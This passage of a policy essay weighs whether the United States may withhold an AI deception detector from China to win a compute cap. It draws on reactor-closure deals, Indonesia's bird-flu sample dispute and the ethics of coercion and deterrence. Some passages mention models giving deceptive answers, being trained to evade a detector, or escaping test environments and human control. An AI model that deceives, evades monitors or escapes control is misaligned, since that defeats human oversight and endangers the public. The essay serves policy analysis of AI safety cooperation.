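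Bulgaria finally closed the reactors because it wanted to join the European Union. In 1999, when the EU was deciding whether to open membership talks, Bulgaria agreed to close units 1 and 2 early. It shut units 3 and 4 the day before it joined in January 2007. The EU also paid hundreds of millions of euros towards closing the plant and replacing its power, far more than the 1993 grant.

Lithuania originally promised not to replace the fuel channels in Ignalina's reactors, so each reactor would have to close once the graphite around its channels had changed shape too much. This prevented repairs from extending a reactor's life, but it left the closing date uncertain. Lithuania later accepted fixed dates in its treaty of accession to the EU. It kept to them even though Ignalina supplied most of its electricity and about nine in ten voters in a 2008 referendum wanted to run unit 2 for longer.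 Turnout was too low for the result to count, and keeping unit 2 open would have broken EU law anyway.

Ukraine had the least to gain from EU politics but still met its main deadline. It had earlier planned to close Chernobyl by 1993, then dropped the plan because it was short of electricity. The 1995 agreement came with a promise of Western support for new energy projects, including two unfinished reactors elsewhere. The European bank approved a loan for those reactors only days before Chernobyl closed. Ukraine rejected the terms in 2001 and finished the reactors in 2004 without the loan. It had closed its plant before settling how to pay for the replacement, much as the Soviet Union would have had to scrap its missiles before receiving Reagan's shield.

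### Whether the repairs kept the reactors running

The upgrades probably helped those who wanted to keep Kozloduy open. By 2002 Bulgaria had made extensive improvements to units 3 and 4, mostly outside the original grant, and international inspectors gave them a favourable review. Bulgarian politicians could reasonably ask why they had to shut reactors that experts considered much safer than before. During a gas shortage in January 2009, Bulgaria's president called for restarting one of them.

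It's less clear that the reactors would have closed sooner without Western help. Bulgaria and Lithuania needed the power, and before any grant arrived, Ukraine had reversed its decision to close Chernobyl. If a reactor would have run anyway, an upgrade made it safer without keeping it open longer.

Suppose an upgrade cuts a reactor's yearly risk of a serious accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the reactor would have run for five more years without the upgrade, its total risk would have been about 1%. With the upgrade, it would take ten years to reach that total. The grants could therefore have kept reactors running for several more years and still reduced the overall danger. Anyone assessing an alignment method that lets China keep using a model for longer should make the same comparison before dismissing the method as harmful.

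### Indonesia withholds its viruses

In 2006 H5N1 bird flu killed 45 of the 55 Indonesians with confirmed infections. Indonesia sent samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), as countries had long done for flu. The laboratories checked how the virus was changing and supplied strains that companies could use to make vaccines. Those companies sold most of their vaccine to rich countries.

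Around the start of 2007 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples to WHO laboratories. She had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. The WHO had said in its 2005 guidelines that its laboratories would not pass samples on without the consent of the country that provided them. Supari wanted a say in what happened to Indonesian viruses and fairer access to the vaccines. In February Indonesia signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter to supply samples in return for help making its own vaccine.

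Indonesia's threat to withhold virus samples was believable because it expected to be among the last to receive any vaccine they helped produce. That reason doesn't apply to the American detector. In the terms used earlier, sharing had a low *dH* for Indonesia, so it could withhold samples without losing much expected protection. Richer countries had much more to lose, because a pandemic strain could emerge in Indonesia and reach them before they had a vaccine.

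The refusal still did harm. Indonesia had half of the world's confirmed human H5N1 cases in 2007 and 2008 (66 of 132), and laboratories abroad could no longer reliably check whether the virus there was becoming resistant to drugs or better at spreading between people. They also had fewer recent strains for updating vaccines. In March 2007 Indonesia promised to resume sharing, but it sent only a few samples over the next year or so. In June 2008 Supari said the government would also stop announcing each bird flu death promptly.

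The dispute lasted more than four years, until WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. From 2007 to 2010, Indonesia recorded 96 H5N1 cases and 83 deaths. Sharing the samples would probably not have saved most of those patients, since no vaccine was widely available. The greater danger was that a strain able to cause a pandemic would go unnoticed, but that didn't happen.

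### What Indonesia won

Some benefits came quickly. In June 2007 GlaxoSmithKline promised 50 million doses for a planned WHO stockpile of H5N1 vaccine. WHO also supported flu vaccine production in developing countries, including at Indonesia's state-owned Bio Farma.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported Supari's argument. It was a different virus, and countries shared it promptly, but rich governments had already reserved most of the vaccine. WHO delivered 78 million doses to 77 poorer countries, but in many places the worst had already passed.

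Under the 2011 framework, countries are supposed to quickly share with WHO's laboratories any flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A vaccine company that wants the viruses signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it might donate about 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as doses are produced and reserve another 10% for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half of its estimated running costs. Their combined share was about $28 million a year when the system began.

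This was a substantial gain, though Indonesia had to share it with other countries and would receive most of it only in a pandemic. A company could also get around the framework's contracts, which cover physical material much more clearly than sequence data. In 2013 researchers made a candidate vaccine virus for a new flu strain, H7N9, without waiting for a sample, by using genetic sequences that Chinese scientists had posted online.

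American alignment methods are even easier to separate from anything physical. A contract that covered the detector's code might not cover a paper that Chinese engineers could use to rebuild the detector. The United States would have to decide in advance whether those engineers could use such a paper freely.

### The talks on other pathogens

The 2011 framework covers only flu viruses with pandemic potential, so it did not help distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines from it within days. Poorer countries again waited while richer ones bought up the early doses. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans.

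WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with 124 countries in favour, none against and 11 abstaining. It outlines a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

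The governments left the details to an annex due by May 2026, but the talks have run past that date. Many developing countries want users of samples and sequences to identify themselves and accept binding obligations before they get access. European governments and the drug industry worry that paperwork will slow research, and many scientists want sequence databases to remain open. Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is complete, so the dispute is also delaying the agreement's other measures.

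The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, has been asking several African governments since late 2025 to share samples and data as part of agreements on American health aid. It could get samples sooner this way, but a country that depends on American money for HIV treatment is in a weak position to ask for vaccines in return.

Nearly twenty years after Indonesia's refusal, governments have still not agreed on general terms for trading pathogen samples for medicines. If talks over an alignment method took that long, the method would probably be obsolete well before they ended.

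### Credibility, compliance and the cost of delay

Indonesia could make a credible threat because it expected to gain little from sharing. The Western donors expected to gain a lot from safer reactors and guarded warheads, so they kept paying even after recipients missed deadlines or refused access. The EU had more leverage over Bulgaria because it could postpone membership without making Kozloduy more dangerous. These cases favour tying a compute cap to something other than the safety method, such as trade or access to chips, and sharing the method with China regardless.

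That would also help with compliance. Bulgaria already had the repairs when its first closure dates arrived, but it still had a reason to comply because it wanted to join the EU. The Russian navy complied because it wanted better security for its own warheads, while other parts of the Russian state turned down help that would have exposed their secrets. Compliance was easier to check at the reactors than at the weapons sites, because anyone can tell whether a power station is running. These cases suggest that China would be more likely to keep a visible limit on large data centres than a promise to open its laboratories.

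Delay did less harm than it could have, partly through luck. Nobody is known to have stolen a Russian warhead, the reactors closed without another disaster, and H5N1 did not start a pandemic. But if each of Kozloduy's four older reactors had a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, running them for an extra 25 reactor-years carried a risk of about 2.5%. With a fast-improving Chinese model, the risk could grow each month that negotiations continued.

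Indonesia also had something new to withhold every time the virus changed, so it could keep up the pressure for years. The reactor donors had much less to withhold once they had installed the equipment. An American laboratory would be in Indonesia's position only while it kept finding safety methods that Chinese researchers couldn't find for themselves.

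## Whether withholding as leverage can be justified

Threatening to withhold the deception detector could be wrong even if it won a compute cap. Withholding it, like Indonesia's refusal to share its virus samples, would leave people outside the negotiations at risk, and some of them could be hurt before the two governments reached a deal. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the United States owes those people and how much safer the bargaining is likely to make them.

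### Offers and threats

The same deal can sound like an offer ("We'll share the detector if you accept the cap") or a threat ("We won't share it unless you do"). Philosophers usually tell the two apart by comparing a proposal with a *baseline*, the situation the other side would be in without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces this approach to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. A robber who demands a passer-by's wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because the passer-by would normally keep both her money and her life. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday without payment is making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays for free.

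The baseline can be what normally happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal improves on the slave's usual treatment, but it is a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. Nozick thought the slave's own preference should decide which baseline to use, which makes the proposal a threat. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that critics object to relying on the recipient's preference.

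American companies publish much of their alignment research, so China normally gets it free. If the US government stopped a company from publishing a method and then offered it to China in exchange for a cap, China would be worse off than in the normal course of events, so the proposal would be a threat. If the company had always meant to keep the method secret, the same proposal would be an offer, unless the United States had a duty to share the method.

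Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion, which many later writers use, judges a proposal against what ought to happen. A proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he has a right to be and he has no reasonable choice but to accept. Jeffrey Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, gives Wertheimer's example of a lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer. The proposal is coercive because the lifeguard already owes the swimmer the rescue, even though the swimmer is better off with the proposal than with no rescue. On this account, a prosecutor who offers a plea bargain does not coerce the defendant, because she was entitled to bring the more serious charge anyway.

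If the United States already owes the detector to the people whom Chinese models endanger, then offering it only if China accepts the cap threatens to wrong those people. The offer may still not coerce the Chinese government, which could refuse and build its own detector. But on Mitchell Berman's view, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what makes a threat wrongful is that carrying it out would be immoral. On that view, threatening to withhold something one owes would be wrong even if Beijing had other choices.

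David Zimmerman thinks an offer can be coercive too, if the person making it stops the recipient from getting something better. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages on an island and prevents anyone from building a boat to leave. Washington would be in a similar position if it barred American scientists from working on safety with Chinese colleagues and then offered to sell Beijing the results.

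Jeffrey Gauthier discusses a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving surgery if the mother becomes his mistress. Wertheimer considers the offer exploitative but says it isn't coercive, because the millionaire owes her nothing. Gauthier replies that permitting such offers can reinforce the inequality that makes people accept them. A market in safety knowledge could do similar damage, because companies that expected to sell their methods to rivals would have a reason to publish less.

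Whether withholding is justified also depends on what the leader demands. Kiener describes the view that a threat to do something legitimate can be wrongful if it has no proper connection to the demand, as when someone threatens to report a crime unless the culprit joins a medical trial. Withholding a deception detector to get a compute cap has such a connection, because the detector and the cap both reduce the danger from AI. Withholding it to get soybean purchases would be much more open to Thorbecke's objection that existential risks shouldn't become bargaining chips.

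### Duties to rescue and to warn

English-speaking countries generally don't require people to rescue strangers. *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980) explains that their courts distinguish inflicting harm from failing to prevent it, and make exceptions only for special relationships. In 1928 a Massachusetts court ruled that a man who had rented a canoe to a drunk customer had no duty to help when the canoe overturned. The customer clung to it for about half an hour, calling for help, before he drowned. France and Germany, by contrast, can punish people who refuse help they could easily have given.

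Most people would think that the canoe owner had a moral duty to help, whatever the court decided, because he could have prevented a death with little trouble. How far this applies to an alignment advance depends on how much the sharer would give up. Telling a Chinese laboratory about a dangerous fault in its model would also take little trouble. Teaching it a training method that would wipe out the American lead would be a far bigger sacrifice, and few people think that bystanders must ruin themselves to save a stranger.

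The duty to share is therefore strongest for methods that protect people and give a rival little advantage. Under the self-interest test, those are also the methods a government can't credibly threaten to withhold. But a company would bear only a small part of the harm from a rival's disaster, so it could credibly threaten to withhold something it ought to share.

Governments have accepted duties to warn more readily than duties to rescue. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, which killed 44 sailors. Since 2015 American intelligence agencies have had a general duty, with some exceptions, to warn people, including foreigners, when they learn of a plan to kill or kidnap them. Before Islamic State attacked Iran and Russia in early 2024, American officials privately warned both governments, apparently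 without asking for anything in return. If the United States will warn Iran, it can hardly argue that rivalry with China removes any duty to report a fault that could kill people.

However, a duty to warn doesn't require sharing the method used to find the danger. Someone who tells a ship's captain about a mine doesn't have to teach him how to build a minesweeper. Similarly, the United States could meet such a duty by telling China which models give deceptive answers and when, without sharing the detector it used to find this out.

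People who help to create a danger usually have a stronger duty to deal with it. American companies published much of the research behind Chinese models, and their rapid releases pressured Chinese laboratories to hurry. This connection is fairly weak, since Chinese developers make their own decisions. It would be much stronger if a Chinese company had built its product on an American open-weight model and the model's developer later discovered a serious fault in it.

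Any such duty is owed mainly to the people at risk, and the Chinese government's own claim is weaker. Suppose an engineer knows how to stop another company's ferries from catching fire, but will explain only if the company stops running them at full speed. The passengers have a much stronger complaint than the company, because they might burn while the two sides argue, whereas the company could slow down or look for the fault itself. Similarly, the Chinese government can make its models safer by testing them for longer, but people in Shanghai, São Paulo or Chicago can't make that decision for it. Only Chinese developers can install the detector in their own models, so withholding it from them also denies everyone else its protection.

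### How likely a deal has to be

A *consequentialist*, who judges actions by their results, would allow the United States to withhold the detector if bargaining would probably prevent more harm than sharing it freely. The illustrative figures below include the risk of catastrophe to everyone but leave out competition, since much of what one country loses in power its rival gains.

Suppose free sharing cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, while a deal that combines the detector with a compute cap cuts it by 10. If the United States never shares after a refusal, bargaining cuts the risk by 10*p* points on average, where *p* is the chance of a deal. Bargaining then reduces the risk more than free sharing only if *p* is above 40%.

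The United States might instead share the detector late after a refusal and keep half its benefit, or 2 points. Bargaining is then better if *10p + 2(1 − p) > 4*, which requires a chance of a deal above 25%. In general, if free sharing is worth *F*, a deal *D* and late sharing *L*, the chance of a deal must exceed *(F − L)/(D − L)*.

Delay also reduces the value of a successful deal. If people remain exposed for so long that the deal cuts the risk by only 8 points, both thresholds rise.

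| After a refusal | If a deal succeeds | Cut in risk after a refusal | Cut in risk with a deal | Chance of a deal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States never shares | It takes effect at once | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| The United States shares late | It takes effect at once | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| The United States never shares | It takes effect after a delay | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| The United States shares late | It takes effect after a delay | 2 | 8 | 33% |

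Late sharing seems more humane, but China may anticipate it and refuse the cap. Suppose the detector is worth 4 to China and accepting the cap would lose it 3. If China would never get the detector otherwise, it gains 1 by agreeing. If it expects to receive the detector late, when it is still worth 2, it does better by refusing. Late sharing lowers the chance of a deal needed to justify withholding to 25%, but it could also lower the actual chance to almost zero.

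Smaller concessions are easier to win, but withholding the detector to get them is harder to justify. If the detector and a promise of incident reports together cut the risk by 5 points, the United States would have to be more than 80% sure of agreement to justify the risk of never sharing the detector. For a cap on frontier training, even 40% seems optimistic after Gao Wen's rejection of a slowdown. Negotiators also tend to be confident in their own plans. If they think the chance of agreement is 50% when it is really 20%, they will cut the risk by an average of 2 points when they could have cut it by 4.

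### Intending a wrong in order to prevent one

Even if withholding the detector after a Chinese refusal would be wrong, the United States might still intend to do it, hoping that China will give in and make withholding unnecessary. Philosophers examined a more extreme version of this problem during the Cold War.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that could prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because spies or leaks would expose it. Retaliating after an attack would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger the whole human race. We normally think it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour stays polite. But the country's intention to retaliate would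 probably save millions of lives. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

Kavka found two more paradoxes. A rational and good person could not form this intention, because she would know that she had conclusive reasons not to act on it. She might therefore be right to make herself a worse person in order to form it. Kavka noted that a country can also hand the decision to people who badly want revenge, or to a machine. An American president who couldn't bring himself to withhold the detector could similarly rely on a law without a waiver, or on an export-control office that bears no responsibility for a disaster.

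Anthony Kenny kept the ordinary principle and concluded that if using nuclear weapons is wrong, so is intending to use them. David Gauthier (not the Gauthier who criticised Wertheimer) argued that if it is rational to adopt the policy, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with Kavka, arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so one can be right and the other wrong. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised. It doesn't arise if a bluff or some other means of dissuasion would work, or if carrying out the threat would serve a useful purpose.

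McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposed nuclear deterrence but rejected the argument that the intention behind it is enough to make it wrong. Some writers had objected that the policy corrupts the leaders who form the intention. McMahan thought it bizarre to worry about this, because the main victims would be the people who died if the policy failed. The same reasoning applies to the detector, where whether American officials have bad intentions matters much less than how many people their policy leaves at risk.

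Even if Kavka is right, his argument gives little support to withholding the detector. It covers threats that are very likely to work, where the country runs only a small risk of having to do the wrong thing. At the 40% threshold, the United States would expect to carry out its threat more often than not. Kavka was also thinking of threats that prevent terrible injustices. A Chinese refusal to accept a cap is hardly comparable to a nuclear attack, especially if American companies don't accept the cap either. Washington also has other means of persuasion, such as tighter chip controls, that wouldn't deprive anyone of a safety method.

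Withholding knowledge is less terrible than nuclear retaliation because it leaves people unprotected rather than directly killing them. But a nuclear threat can succeed without killing anyone, whereas withholding the detector leaves people exposed throughout the negotiations even if the threat succeeds.

The United States could bluff by threatening to withhold the detector while secretly planning to share it. McMahan distinguishes a rule against threatening to do wrong from a rule against intending to do it, and a bluff breaks only the rule against threats. He also thinks it would be absurd to condemn a nuclear deterrent that is purely a bluff for being deceitful. Deceit is a bigger problem when the aim is to get the other side to report its AI incidents honestly. American officials also leak, and if China saw through the bluff, the threat would only have delayed sharing the detector.

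### People who have not agreed to the risk

A government that withholds safety knowledge as leverage puts its own citizens, its rival's citizens and everyone else at risk. Principles of self-defence do little to justify this. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, appeals to the principle that when a wrongdoer forces someone to choose between harming him and being harmed, the victim may let the wrongdoer bear the harm. This might allow Washington to burden a reckless Chinese laboratory, but it would not justify endangering a Brazilian hospital that the laboratory's model attacks, because the hospital has not forced that choice on anyone. Lewis made a similar point about nuclear retaliation, which would have fallen mostly on people the Soviet leadership already oppressed.

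The United States can't ask eight billion people for permission, but it could argue that they would agree if they understood the odds. When the chance of a deal is above the threshold, bargaining lowers the average risk for everyone, so each person has some reason to accept it. Bargaining is easier to defend than sacrificing one person to save five, because nobody knows in advance that they will lose.

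However, American negotiators may find bargaining worthwhile even when everyone else would be safer with free sharing. Suppose a catastrophe would do the United States 100 units of harm, and sharing the detector would lose it 3 units in competition. Free sharing would cut the risk by 4 points, which is worth 4 units, for a net gain of 1. A deal would cut the risk by 10 points, for a net gain of 7. If the United States could commit to withholding the detector after a refusal, it would prefer to bargain whenever the chance of a deal was above about 14%. People in Brazil or Kenya, who neither gain nor lose from the competition, would prefer free sharing unless the chance was above 40%. If the chance is 20%, bargaining gains the United States an average of 1.4 units instead of 1, but the average cut in everyone's risk falls from 4 points to 2.

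Other governments therefore have good reason to want a say. The United States could tell them that it has a method, roughly what danger the method addresses, and when it will stop waiting for China. They might accept a short delay in return for a better chance of a cap, or they might offer Beijing something themselves. Consulting them would stop one country from deciding alone how much danger the rest should accept for the sake of its negotiations, though it would not amount to everyone's consent, since many governments don't represent their people well.

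### The leader's own models

In the ferry example, suppose the engineer's company runs its own ferries at full speed through the same waters. Its demand that the other company slow down would seem less like concern for passengers and more like an attempt to win them as customers.

The United States would have the same problem if it asked China for a cap while American laboratories continued as before. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Anthropic said in June that slowing development "would likely be a good thing", and that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on shared safety standards. The article also mentions reports that employees at both companies fear their unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. People in other countries could reasonably ask why they should go without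 protection from Chinese models to win a kind of restraint that American companies recommend but don't practise.

China is also becoming harder to describe as uniquely careless. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent tests of extreme risks, and DeepSeek has paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Published tests don't prove that these models are safe, but they do suggest that Chinese developers are willing to improve without a threat. That makes it harder to justify exposing the public to risk to put pressure on them.

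A one-sided cap might increase the danger from American models. If American companies used their more secure lead to deploy riskier systems, adding 3 points to the total risk, the deal would cut that risk by 7 points instead of 10. The chance of a deal would then have to be above 57% to justify withholding, if refusal meant never sharing. A secure lead might instead make American companies more patient. The benefit of a cap on both countries wouldn't depend on how American companies used their lead. If such a cap cut the total risk by 15 points, the threshold would fall to 27%, and China would probably be more willing to accept it.

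### Withholding for safety and for advantage

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* distinguishes the danger that working with a rival will advance harmful AI capabilities around the world from the danger that it will improve the rival's strategic position. The first is a reason to keep a method from everyone, including allies and the public, while the second is a reason to keep it only from the rival.

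Sometimes the same method raises both concerns. The efficient model designs that RAND traces to interpretability research would help China in particular, but they would also make powerful AI cheaper for criminals. Officials who care mainly about keeping their country's lead can then cite only the risk from criminals.

A government's willingness to sell a method is some evidence of its reasons for withholding it. If officials believe a cyberattack test would teach people to build weapons, no tariff cut should persuade them to hand it over. A compute cap could persuade them, because it might limit what the recipient can do with the test. A government that calls a method too dangerous to share, but would exchange it for soybean purchases, is probably withholding it to gain an advantage.

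Philosophers disagree about whether the reason behind an action can make it wrong. In *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Walen criticises Victor Tadros's view that people use others as a means when they plan for those others to serve as tools. On Tadros's view, withholding the detector as leverage is especially objectionable if the plan depends on frightening Beijing with the danger to Chinese citizens. Withholding it because it would also help build weapons might leave the same citizens exposed, but their exposure would be a side effect. If Walen is right about motives, officials with selfish reasons could still be doing the right thing if good enough reasons for it exist.

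Seeking an advantage isn't always selfish either. An American official may sincerely believe the world will be safer if the United States develops the most powerful AI first. But Chinese officials can believe the same about China, and third countries may trust neither. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that AI researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. It recommended openness about any move towards greater secrecy. A government that claims to withhold a method for safety could likewise let independent experts examine its reasons.

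### Conditions that leave fewer people exposed

The United States could limit its bargaining to knowledge that nobody needs urgently. It would immediately report a fault that let a Chinese model break out of its test environment, along with a fix if it had one. It could hold back a version of the detector that ran at half the cost, because laboratories could use the older version in the meantime. This would avoid most of the harm of withholding but also give up much of the leverage, because China would have less reason to accept a cap for a cheaper detector than for a first one.

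Another option is to set a deadline. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) says that researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company that can fix it before they tell the public, though it warns against applying such lessons to AI too quickly. Many researchers give the company about 90 days. The United States could similarly offer China the detector in exchange for a cap, and promise to publish the detector after 90 days whatever happens.

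If the benefits build up evenly over five years, a 90-day delay reduces the detector's value from 4 points to 3.8 and a deal's value from 10 to 9.5. Bargaining is then worthwhile if the chance of a deal is above about 4%. But a detector worth 4 to China would still be worth 3.8 after the deadline, so China should give up no more than 0.2 to get it sooner. That might be enough for a meeting between engineers or a few incident reports, but not for a cap.

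Conditions on how the recipient uses a method are easier to defend than conditions on its wider behaviour. The United States could require Chinese laboratories to install the detector, report its failures and not train models to evade it. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* considers patients who join a medical trial only because they have no other way to get treatment. It argues that researchers may still impose conditions the patients would rather refuse, if those conditions are justified, for example by their value to society. Similarly, a lifeguard who owes a swimmer a rescue may still tell him to stop struggling, because this helps her save him.

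The United States could also protect people without giving up the method it hopes to trade. Chinese laboratories could send recordings of their models' activations to American engineers, who would run the detector and report which answers looked false. China would get warnings about its current models without accepting a cap, and could have the detector itself if it accepted one. Beijing might refuse to send a rival data from its best models. The service would also be too slow to monitor millions of conversations, though a few thousand answers might be enough to test a model before release.
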